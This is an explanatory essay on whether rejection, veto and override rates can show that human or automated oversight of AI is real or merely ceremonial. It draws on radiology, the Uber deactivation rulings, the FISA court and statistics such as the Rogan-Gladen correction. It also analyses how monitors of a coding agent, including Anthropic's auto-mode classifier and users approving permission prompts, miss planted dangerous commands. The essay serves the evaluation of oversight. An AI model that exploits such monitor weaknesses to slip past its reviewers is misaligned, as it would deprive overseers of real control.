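# Can veto and rejection rates show whether AI oversight is real or ceremonial?

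## What is being counted, and what would make oversight real?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a developer may have to approve each command before a coding assistant runs it, and a board at the company that built the assistant may have to approve the model before the company sells it. Each of these is a gate, a point where a reviewer must approve something before it goes ahead. The reviewer can be a person, a committee or an automated check such as a classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories such as safe and unsafe).

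Laws now call for gates of this kind, and organisations point to them when asked who is in charge of their AI systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that critics worry oversight may be "a mere vehicle to legitimize imperfect AI systems". Oversight is ceremonial, or rubber-stamping, when someone carries out and records a review that does not change what happens.

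A gate's rejection rate is the number of refusals divided by everything submitted to it over a stated period. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checked the requests. Suppose she receives 100 requests in a month and approves 97. Her rejection rate is 3% whether she read all 100 with care and found three that were dangerous, or paid little attention and refused three because a field in the form was blank.

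### Four counts and their denominators

People who cite refusals as evidence of oversight may be counting blocked deployments, conditioned releases, overridden agent actions or red-team objections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital radiology department that can illustrate all four. The department uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in head scans.

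In their example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the medical conditions it has handled badly. This blocks a deployment, and it is also a veto if the people who want the tool cannot override the decision. A count of such blocks is informative only if we know how many deployments came up for a decision. One block among two proposals suggests a very different reviewer, or a very different set of proposals, from one block among forty.

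The hospital's governance committee approves the tool but limits it to certain patient groups. This is a conditioned release, meaning an approval that requires changes, restricted access or added safeguards. A count of refusals would miss it. The natural denominator for a rate of conditioned releases is the number of approved releases, but dividing by all submissions is also possible and gives a different percentage. Conditions also range from real restrictions, such as excluding half the patients, to minor ones, such as adding a line to the user manual.

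An override is a person's decision to set aside what an AI system recommended, warned of or proposed to do. A radiologist makes one by changing a report that an AI tool drafted. With an AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps on its own, the override applies to an action, such as when a clerk stops a hospital's scan-booking agent from cancelling a follow-up scan. The share of an agent's actions that people stop depends on which actions are counted. If the agent attempts 1,000 actions and submits 50 of them to a person, who rejects five, then people stopped 0.5% of all the actions it attempted but 10% of those it submitted. The second figure is the rejection rate, and it leaves out the 950 actions that were never submitted for approval.

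A red team is a group of people whose job is to find faults in a system or plan before anyone uses it. Its objections differ from the other things counted here because a red team can usually only object, and someone else decides what to do. If the hospital's red team reports that the tool overlooks small bleeds in images from an older scanner, the report doesn't stop anything by itself. A count of objections is therefore of little use without the disposition of each one, meaning whether the hospital fixed the fault, accepted it as a risk, rejected the objection or left it open. The denominator is every objection raised, but that total depends on how the red team groups its findings, since it can report one fault as a single objection or as six.

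The decisions also differ in who makes them, how often, and how much delay or conflict a refusal causes. A radiologist may face the choice to override many times in a shift, and each override takes a few minutes. A clinical lead or a company board decides on a deployment perhaps a handful of times a year, and saying no can mean months of delay and a quarrel with colleagues. Gaube and colleagues list frequency, effort, economic cost and damage to reputation among the things that determine whether an intervention is feasible. A 5% override rate and a 5% block rate therefore measure different things. With four deployment decisions a year, the annual block rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

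The counts also affect one another. In the hospital, a radiologist who keeps correcting the tool can report the pattern, and the clinical lead may suspend the tool in response. Overrides then fall to zero. Someone who followed only that count might conclude that the radiologists had given up, when their objections had got the tool suspended.

### What makes a review real

Oversight seems to be real when three conditions hold. First, the reviewer can tell good submissions from bad ones. Second, the reviewer has the authority to refuse a submission and enough time to decide whether to. Third, the review stops or changes some submissions that would otherwise have gone ahead as they were.

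The last condition is best read as requiring that the review would have changed what happened to a bad submission if one had arrived. A gate may receive no bad submissions for a whole year, in which case an alert reviewer and a sleeping one leave the same record. It would be unfair to call the alert reviewer's oversight ceremonial just because there was nothing to stop.

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. To do that, they argue, a person needs causal power (some action of theirs can avert the harm), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it), self-control (they can decide on that action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). On their view, the first three also make someone morally responsible for an outcome,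 so they describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

Most of this maps easily onto the three conditions. Epistemic access allows a reviewer to tell good from bad. Causal power is authority, provided the authority is genuine. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace where nobody takes the person's actions into account. This matters for counting because a refusal that colleagues later ignore is still logged as a refusal.

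Self-control includes staying attentive as well as sober. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Too little time has a similar effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were about interface design and did not set out to measure how many errors people caught, but the time available per answer suggests that a review can look thorough on paper without being thorough in practice.

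Authority and understanding may also be harder to separate than a list of conditions implies. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured feelings rather than skill, but the results fit the idea that people who cannot affect a decision soon stop feeling involved in it.

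The three conditions do not include fitting intentions. One could object that a reviewer who can spot errors and has full authority and plenty of time may still approve everything to please the boss, but that reviewer changes no outcomes and so already fails the third condition. Intentions explain why a gate fails, but they are not a separate requirement. They do affect what a count means. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives a hypothetical example in which a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its staff, and the designers of its algorithm, not to decide for the policyholder too often. The firm would refuse many claims, and the number of refusals would mostly reflect that instruction.

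Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say this requires that the right information is available, that the overseer notices it, interprets it correctly and is able to act, and that a workable action exists. Their account differs from that of Sterz and colleagues in emphasis, but the difference affects what evidence is available. An auditor can inspect a reviewer's powers, training and workload before anything goes wrong. Nobody can directly observe whether the review reduced harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A rejection rate records how often reviewers used their power to refuse, but not whether refusing did any good.

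### How the law tells a review from a gesture

European law already distinguishes meaningful human involvement from ceremonial oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions with meaningful human involvement fall outside the article, so companies have a reason to add a person to the process whether or not that person does anything.

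Under the official European guidance quoted by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a company may not get around Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, points out that the person intervening must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority concedes that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful". In its draft, it instead asks practical questions, such as whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and how they can go against it. A reviewer can catch an alarming sum of money caused by a misplaced comma only if the process lets them check the figure and act on what they find.

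Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. None of this is binding yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

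The best example of a court weighing whether a review was real is a set of three cases that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on 4 April 2023. A group of London drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to learn how their algorithms matched drivers with passengers, set fares and scored drivers for likely fraud. As Metikoš explains, the court held that the GDPR's right to such information covers only solely automated decisions, and it granted most of the requests. Metikoš criticises one consequence of this reading, which is that the right doesn't apply when a person formally makes a decision that an algorithm largely determines.

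One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that software only raised the suspicion. It said employees on a specialised risk team then investigated, following internal protocols, and two of them had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the district court had accepted this description as enough for meaningful human intervention, as the law firm De Clercq reported at the time.

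The appeal judges wanted to see what Uber's review team had done. The team worked from Kraków, and most of the drivers had never had a chance to give their side. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the ruling, the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and based its final decision on that conversation. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act.

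They did not reach that view for all four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the court found three of the deactivations to be solely automated. In the fourth case, Uber had held a personal interview with the driver before deactivating the account, and this made human intervention sufficiently plausible. The distinction is reasonable as a matter of proof, but it requires less than the three conditions do. An interview shows that a person gathered information, but not that anything the driver said could have prevented the deactivation.

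In a later case, the Dutch authority fined Uber just under €825 million in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

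### Which refusals were the right ones

If Uber had been able to tell the Amsterdam judges that its risk team dismissed 3% of the fraud alerts it received, that would have helped show that the team could overrule the software's alerts and sometimes did. The judges would still have needed to know which alerts the team dismissed.

The example of the reviewer from the beginning shows why. If four of her 100 requests should be refused, the base rate, meaning the share of requests that should be refused, is 4%. The table compares the careful and drowsy versions of her month.

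| | Deserve refusal (4) | Acceptable (96) |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused (3)** | Hits: careful 3, drowsy 0 | False alarms: careful 0, drowsy 3 |
| **Approved (97)** | Misses: careful 1, drowsy 4 | Correct approvals: careful 96, drowsy 93 |

The hit rate is the share of unacceptable submissions that the reviewer refuses. It is three out of four, or 75%, in the month when she is careful and zero in the month when she is drowsy. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable submissions that she refuses. It is zero in the careful month and three out of 96, or about 3%, in the drowsy one.

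An organisation can read the row totals, 3 and 97, from its records. To find the column totals, somebody has to establish independently which requests deserved refusal. In radiology, a later scan may settle whether there was a bleed. When a board keeps a product off the market, nobody will ever see whether it would have done harm, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

Both rates are necessary because a good score on either one alone is easy to achieve. A reviewer who refuses everything has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in, and that threshold depends partly on how the overseer judges the costs of errors and of interventions. Two reviewers who are equally good at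 spotting problems can therefore have quite different rejection rates, because one requires stronger evidence before rejecting. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate reflects how well a reviewer tells good from bad. Gaube and colleagues name productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one way organisations undermine oversight, and such a target can lower both rates even if the reviewer sees the problems as clearly as before.

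## What can a rejection rate prove by arithmetic alone?

A reviewer's rejection rate depends on how many bad submissions arrive, how many of those she catches and how often she refuses something acceptable. Let R stand for the rejection rate, p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Her refusals of bad submissions make up p × h of everything submitted, and her refusals of acceptable ones make up (1 − p) × f. Adding the two gives all her refusals:

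R = p·h + (1 − p)·f

For the careful reviewer with four bad requests out of 100, this comes to 4% × 75% + 96% × 0%, or 3%. For the drowsy reviewer, it comes to 4% × 0% + 96% × 3.1%, which is also 3%.

Epidemiologists know the same equation from screening tests, where a positive test replaces a refusal, h is the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f is its specificity. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warned that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain that this is because the equation has three unknowns and the data supply only one number. Researchers often ignore the warning. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies, none of which estimated the true prevalence or indicated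 how accurate its tests were.

### Three reviewers with the same rate

Suppose an AI agent submits 10,000 actions for approval and 100 of them are dangerous. Reviewer A refuses 90 of the dangerous actions and 210 harmless ones. Reviewer B refuses 14 dangerous actions and 286 harmless ones. Reviewer C reads nothing and refuses 3% of the actions at random, on average three dangerous ones and 297 harmless ones.

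| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused (of 100) | Harmless actions refused (of 9,900) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 210 | 90% | 2.1% | 3% |
| B | 14 | 286 | 14% | 2.9% | 3% |
| C | 3 | 297 | 3% | 3.0% | 3% |

A manager who saw only the last column couldn't tell the best of the three from the one who reads nothing.

Reviewer B is plausible. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuse 3% of its permission requests. When Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of them refused it. Nobody knows what share of commands is dangerous in everyday use, so only those two numbers can be compared with Reviewer B's.

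Reading the refusals alone can mislead an auditor, because even a good test produces mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. Of reviewer A's 300 refusals, 210 were mistakes, so an auditor who read nothing else might take A for a poor reviewer. Lewis and Torgerson give a British example in which about 1% of a herd of cattle has tuberculosis. A blood test detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, so an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected.

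A high rejection rate can be as uninformative as a low one. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed or failed each test conversation, and in one set of 381 conversations it failed 121, or 32%. In all 121, the agent had hung and returned no reply. A separate AI judge noted possible quality problems in 144 conversations where the agent did reply, but the gate passed all 144 because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. Someone who saw only the 32% might have thought the gate was strict about quality.

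### What the base rate adds

The rejection rate does prove something once we know p. Suppose 5% of submissions are bad and the reviewer refuses 1%. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 are bad and she refuses ten. Even if all ten refusals were correct, she caught at most ten of the 50, so her hit rate cannot be above 20%. In general,

h ≤ R/p

The other bound applies when she refuses more than the base rate. Suppose 2% of submissions are bad and she refuses 10%. Out of 1,000 submissions, 20 are bad and she refuses 100. At least 80 of the refused submissions were therefore acceptable, out of 980 acceptable ones in all, so her false-alarm rate is at least 8.2%. In general,

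f ≥ (R − p)/(1 − p)

Neither bound needs an exact base rate. Knowing that at least 5% of submissions are bad is enough to cap the hit rate, and knowing that at most 2% are bad is enough to set a minimum false-alarm rate. This is useful because even careful checkers miss things. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If checkers undercount the bad submissions, the cap on the hit rate is still valid but higher than it needs to be, while the minimum false-alarm rate is too high and could be unfair to the reviewer.

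The bounds can show that a reviewer makes mistakes, but no rejection rate can prove that she does better than chance, even if we know the base rate p exactly. A reviewer who refuses at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that both equal R, and these values satisfy the equation for any p.

When dangerous actions are rare, the cap on the hit rate also stops being useful. With p at 1% and R at 3%, as for reviewers A, B and C, the hit rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, but the false-alarm rate must lie between 2.0% and 3.0%. Since 99 of every 100 actions are harmless, the rejection rate mostly reflects how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions.

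Anthropic's use of a refusal count has this problem. The company offers a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's false-alarm rate as 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. The August 2026 post reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a refusal by the classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at that false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, so a classifier that had never caught anything dangerous could produce the same figure. Anthropic's better evidence is that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company planted in testers' sessions.

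### Working back to the base rate

If someone has measured h and f, the equation can also run the other way and give an estimate of how many submissions were bad. It helps to rewrite it first, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) does for medical tests:

R = f + (h − f)·p

The rejection rate starts at f when nothing is bad and rises with p at a slope of h − f. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two epidemiologists:

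p = (R − f)/(h − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an HIV survey in East Africa for errors in the rapid test it used. In the survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected women. The corrected estimate is (5.3 − 3.1)/(94.1 − 3.1), or 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or several times higher than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was based on only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive.

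Researchers have begun to apply the same correction to AI systems that grade other AI systems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates h and f from a calibration set labeled by people, then uses them to correct the AI judge's raw rate on new material.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so h is about 83%. Suppose the classifier refused 1% of actions at another company. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the correction gives (1 − 0.4)/(83 − 0.4), so about 0.7% of those actions were dangerous. This assumes that the classifier behaves there as it did on the actions of Anthropic's staff. If its false-alarm rate at the other company were 0.8%, which is still low, the estimate would fall by two thirds, to 0.24%.

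The correction assumes that h and f carry over from where they were measured, and Edwards and colleagues list this among the conditions for using it. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. The assumption is probably even less reliable for human reviewers. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer with her own project at stake may be more careful or more hurried.

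An impossible result from the correction can show that an assumption is wrong. If the classifier refused 0.3% of a very large number of actions, the estimate of p would be negative, so the false-alarm rate on those actions could not be 0.4%.

The correction works worst for the reviewers we would most like to check. It divides by h − f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when this gap is small. The gap is 88 percentage points for reviewer A and 11 for reviewer B. If we overestimate the false-alarm rate by 0.4 points, correcting the error raises the estimate of p from 1% to 1.5% for A and from 1% to 4.4% for B. For reviewer C the gap is zero, so no estimate is possible. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it does better than chance, which C's review does not.

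An analyst can calculate a range for p from rough ranges for h and f, the approach used in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). If the classifier's hit rate h is between 70% and 90% and its false-alarm rate f is between 0.3% and 0.5%, a 1% rejection rate means that about 0.6% to 1% of actions were dangerous.

### Few refusals, or none

So far the number of decisions has been large enough to treat R as known. But a board that approves product releases may decide on only a few each year, and often has never refused one.

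Suppose a board has approved all 20 releases it reviewed. If its true refusal rate were 14%, the chance of 20 approvals in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so the record is compatible with any true refusal rate up to about 14%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the number of cases and gives 15%. Both calculations assume the releases are independent, although a real board may see the same product several times.

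The 14% is a worst case. For a best estimate, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, recommend 1 divided by 2.5 times the number of cases, which here gives 2%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the upper limit depends heavily on what one believed beforehand. If every refusal rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the upper limit after 20 approvals is 13.3%. Other starting assumptions that statisticians also regard as neutral can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that people should state what they already know, because data with no refusals cannot determine the rate on their own.

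These figures put a limit on how often the board refuses, but not on how many releases are bad. In another batch of Zhang and colleagues' coffee orders, the automated gate failed none of 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. They conclude that a rate of zero cannot bound the true number of defects without independent data from people. This is right if we don't know what share of defective conversations the gate catches. If tests had shown that it catches 90% of them, a result of no failures in 100 conversations would suggest that at most about 3% were defective.

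To judge whether a board is ceremonial, we can compare how well two hypotheses predict its record. Suppose a working board would refuse 5% of submissions and a ceremonial one would refuse none. The working board has a 54% chance of approving 12 in a row (0.95^12), and the ceremonial board is certain to. The 12 approvals therefore favour "ceremonial" by 1 to 0.54, or less than 2 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now think it 65% likely that the board is ceremonial. It would take 45 approvals in a row to reach 10 to 1, or more than 11 years at four decisions a year.

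The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% refusal rate. If a working board would refuse 20% of submissions, 12 approvals favour "ceremonial" by almost 15 to 1. If it would refuse 1%, they are almost no evidence either way. A working board's rate could well be that low if applicants drop or repair weak proposals because they expect a refusal.

One veto can outweigh many approvals. Suppose a working board vetoes 5% of releases and a ceremonial one vetoes 1 in 1,000, by fluke. A single veto is then 50 times as likely to come from a working board as from a ceremonial one. A record of 12 approvals and one veto is still about 27 times as likely.

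The argument assumes that a ceremonial board would almost never issue such a veto. That is plausible when a veto works against the interests of the people who issue it. Myers (1998) makes a similar argument about foreign-policy advisers in *When biased advice is a good thing*. A biased adviser's unexpected recommendation alerts the leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If board members' bonuses depend on a launch and they stop it anyway, they have probably seen something serious.

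A refusal is weak evidence of careful review when refusing takes little effort. A clerk who returns forms with blank fields may refuse 3% of them without reading the rest. If a careful clerk would refuse 5%, the careful clerk is only 5/3 times as likely to refuse a given form. An organisation that wants to look strict can also stage a veto.

Even a costly veto may be a mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe how the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The programme tested for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the earlier results and expert advice, they put the test's false positive rate at one in 14,000, which meant the chance that she had the disorder was only 5.3%. A release board's veto would be much more likely to be right, because bad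 releases are surely more common than one in 250,000. A costly veto is strong evidence that a board can and will refuse a release, but weaker evidence that it refused the right one.

### Trends and differences between reviewers

An organisation that tracks its rejection rate over several years will see a clear rise when dangerous actions become more common only if its reviewers were already catching many of them. The size of the rise is proportional to h − f, the share of dangerous actions a reviewer rejects minus the share of safe ones. If the share of dangerous actions doubles from 1% to 2%, reviewer A's rejection rate rises from 3% to 3.9%, B's rises from 3% to 3.1% and C's stays at 3%.

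A loss of attention is even harder to see. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If 1% of commands were dangerous and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the same decline would lower the rejection rate by 0.12 percentage points, which ordinary weekly variation could easily hide.

A large change in the rejection rate can have several explanations. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in its earlier post and 97% in August 2026, so the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the mix of users and of commands that trigger a prompt may have changed. The company writes that a 97% approval rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". That may be true, and the 13.6% hit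 rate supports it, but the approval rate would look the same if nearly all the commands were fine.

Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. Again, the base rates may differ, since a developer can reject a safe plan because she would rather build the feature another way.

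Comparisons between reviewers are more useful when they receive cases at random. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to a statistical method built on such comparisons, notes that organisations often assign cases at random to be fair, or nearly at random because of shift rotations. Over many cases, the base rate is then about the same for every reviewer, so a lasting gap in rejection rates must come from a difference in h or f.

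The gap between two reviewers' refusal rates proves a minimum amount of error, even if nobody knows what share of submissions should be refused. Suppose one reviewer refuses 2% and another 6%. If both had judged the same 1,000 submissions, they would have disagreed on at least 40, and one of them would have been wrong each time. If submissions are assigned at random, the same reasoning holds on average, so their error rates must add up to at least 4%.

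We need a second number to find out who is making the errors. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* reports that a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates would diagnose pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th in 12.3%. The researchers also counted misses, meaning patients who went home without a diagnosis but received one within a few days.

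Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. With the same base rate, more misses mean a lower hit rate, so by the equation, a radiologist who still diagnoses more patients must be raising more false alarms. She is worse on both measures, which points to lower skill. This reasoning depends on patients being randomly assigned, because a radiologist who saw sicker patients would have more diagnoses and more misses even if she were as skilled as the others.

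The researchers also simulated a rule that made all radiologists use the same threshold for diagnosis. It reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed ones, and made the overall outcome worse. The less skilled radiologists had been diagnosing more patients partly to make up for what they could not see.

Comparing several reviewers' decisions on the same submissions can help when nobody can find out afterwards which ones were bad. Lewis and Torgerson explain a method for doing this that goes back to Hui and Walter. Suppose three people each review the same 100 submissions without conferring. Each submission produces one of eight patterns, such as refuse, refuse, approve. The eight counts must add up to 100, so seven of them are independent. That is enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Two reviewers are enough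 if they both review two groups with different base rates, though the method works poorly when those base rates are close together.

The method assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Lewis and Torgerson doubt this for medical tests that rely on the same biology, and it is just as doubtful for colleagues with the same training or classifiers built on the same model. If all three reviewers skip the attachments, they will agree on every submission whose fault is in an attachment, and the calculation will count their agreement as accuracy.

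## Why might a working gate almost never refuse?

A reviewer may refuse very little because applicants have learned not to submit anything she would refuse. People have argued for decades over whether this explains why the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has refused so few applications. Congress created the court in 1978 to decide whether federal agencies may wiretap or search people they suspect of being spies or terrorists. Its eleven federal judges take week-long turns on duty. The proceedings are secret, and the duty judge hears only from the government.

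From 1979 to 2012, agencies submitted 33,900 requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and its judges denied eleven, or 0.03%. Critics in Congress, universities and the press often cite this rate as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Conor Clarke argues that the rate shows very little, because the requests that reach the judges are not a random sample of the surveillance the government would like to carry out.

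### Why weak requests may never reach the judge

Clarke starts from the fact that applications take up lawyers' and intelligence officers' time, and that losing is embarrassing for a lawyer who has to face the same few judges again. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, suggests that refusals probably also count against a government lawyer in performance reviews. Lin has not worked on these applications and is guessing from how most organisations behave.

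Clarke also argues that the applicants know the standard. An agency that has filed 33,900 requests has a good idea of whether the next one will be approved.

These two points alone wouldn't explain an approval rate of 99.97%. Suppose a warrant is worth ten times the effort of applying for it. An agency would then have reason to file any request with a better than 10% chance of success, and judges would refuse plenty of them. Clarke's argument therefore depends heavily on a third point, that the government usually learns before filing how the judge is likely to rule.

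Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described how this works in two letters to Congress. The government submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff studies the draft, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer relays it to the government. The government can then add information, change the request, ask for a hearing, file the request unchanged or drop it. The approval rates the press quotes cover only final applications.

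A government lawyer whose draft has an 80% chance of success finds out before filing either how to improve it or that it will fail, so she has little reason to file a request that might lose. This is called selection before submission, where applicants drop or repair weak proposals because they expect a refusal.

Walton also reported that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes to the information the government had provided or the powers it received, as a result of the court's questions or actions. He cautioned that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. In March 2026, a later presiding judge, James Boasberg, said that the judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). They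 may ask, for example, how the government knows that a suspect, and not his wife, will be using a certain computer.

If Clarke is right, other courts that hear only the applicant should also approve nearly everything, and they do. State and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and judges approved 99.93% of them. Judges also approved 760 of 763 requests in the year to September 2008 for warrants that let the police search a place and tell the owner later.

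Clarke uses these figures against two rival explanations. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, attributed its approval rate to the law's low standard of proof. But police who want to delay telling the owner about a search have to meet an extra requirement, and they succeed almost as often. Others have pointed out that Republican presidents first appointed most of the surveillance court's judges. But ordinary wiretap requests go to a much more politically mixed group of judges, who approve them at nearly the same rate.

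### The selection idea behind the argument

Clarke's argument builds on *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), which presents a model of which lawsuits go to trial and which settle. The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side estimates that position with some error. When the conduct was clearly lawful or clearly unlawful, both sides predict the same verdict and settle to save the cost of a trial.

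Plaintiffs and defendants are more likely to disagree about close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff thinks her case lies exactly at the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate of her case is one standard deviation lower gives her a 16% chance. If she instead thinks her case falls two standard deviations short of the standard, and the defendant's estimate is again one standard deviation lower, they put her chance at 2.2% and 0.1%. That gap is too small to justify a trial.

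Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50% as predictions become more accurate, whether the law is generous or harsh to plaintiffs.

The same reasoning leads to an approval rate near 100% for surveillance requests because only the agency chooses which requests to file. It can't settle with a suspect who doesn't know about the request, so it has to file to get what it wants. It files the requests that are likely to be approved, including easy ones that would have settled in a lawsuit, and holds back the rest.

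Klerman and Lee find good evidence that selection happens. In one study, Klerman looked at private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century, when judges stopped accepting settlements and began taking jury verdicts in settled cases too. The change probably surprised the parties at first, so the verdicts showed how settled cases would have ended at trial. Juries convicted in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had.

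Priest and Klein also believed that selection was too strong for anyone to learn anything about the law or the judges from win rates. Klerman and Lee reject this because people predict outcomes imperfectly, so selection is usually only partial, and differences in win rates between judges or over time can still be informative. Clarke makes a weaker claim than Priest and Klein, that the government's success rate is not meaningful evidence of neglect by itself.

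### A rubber stamp would have the same record

Suppose an agency is considering 100 requests, 80 sound and 20 weak. If it expects the court to refuse weak requests, it might repair five of them, drop the other 15 and file 85. If it knows that the court approves everything, it files all 100. The court's approval rate would be 100% in both cases.

Clarke explains how a working court could approve almost everything, but this doesn't show that the surveillance court works. He accepts that someone could call the judges who approve ordinary wiretaps rubber stamps too. Ordinary wiretaps also face a later check that the surveillance court lacks, because the evidence usually comes up at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. The police therefore have a reason to prepare a sound application even if they expect the first judge to sign anything.

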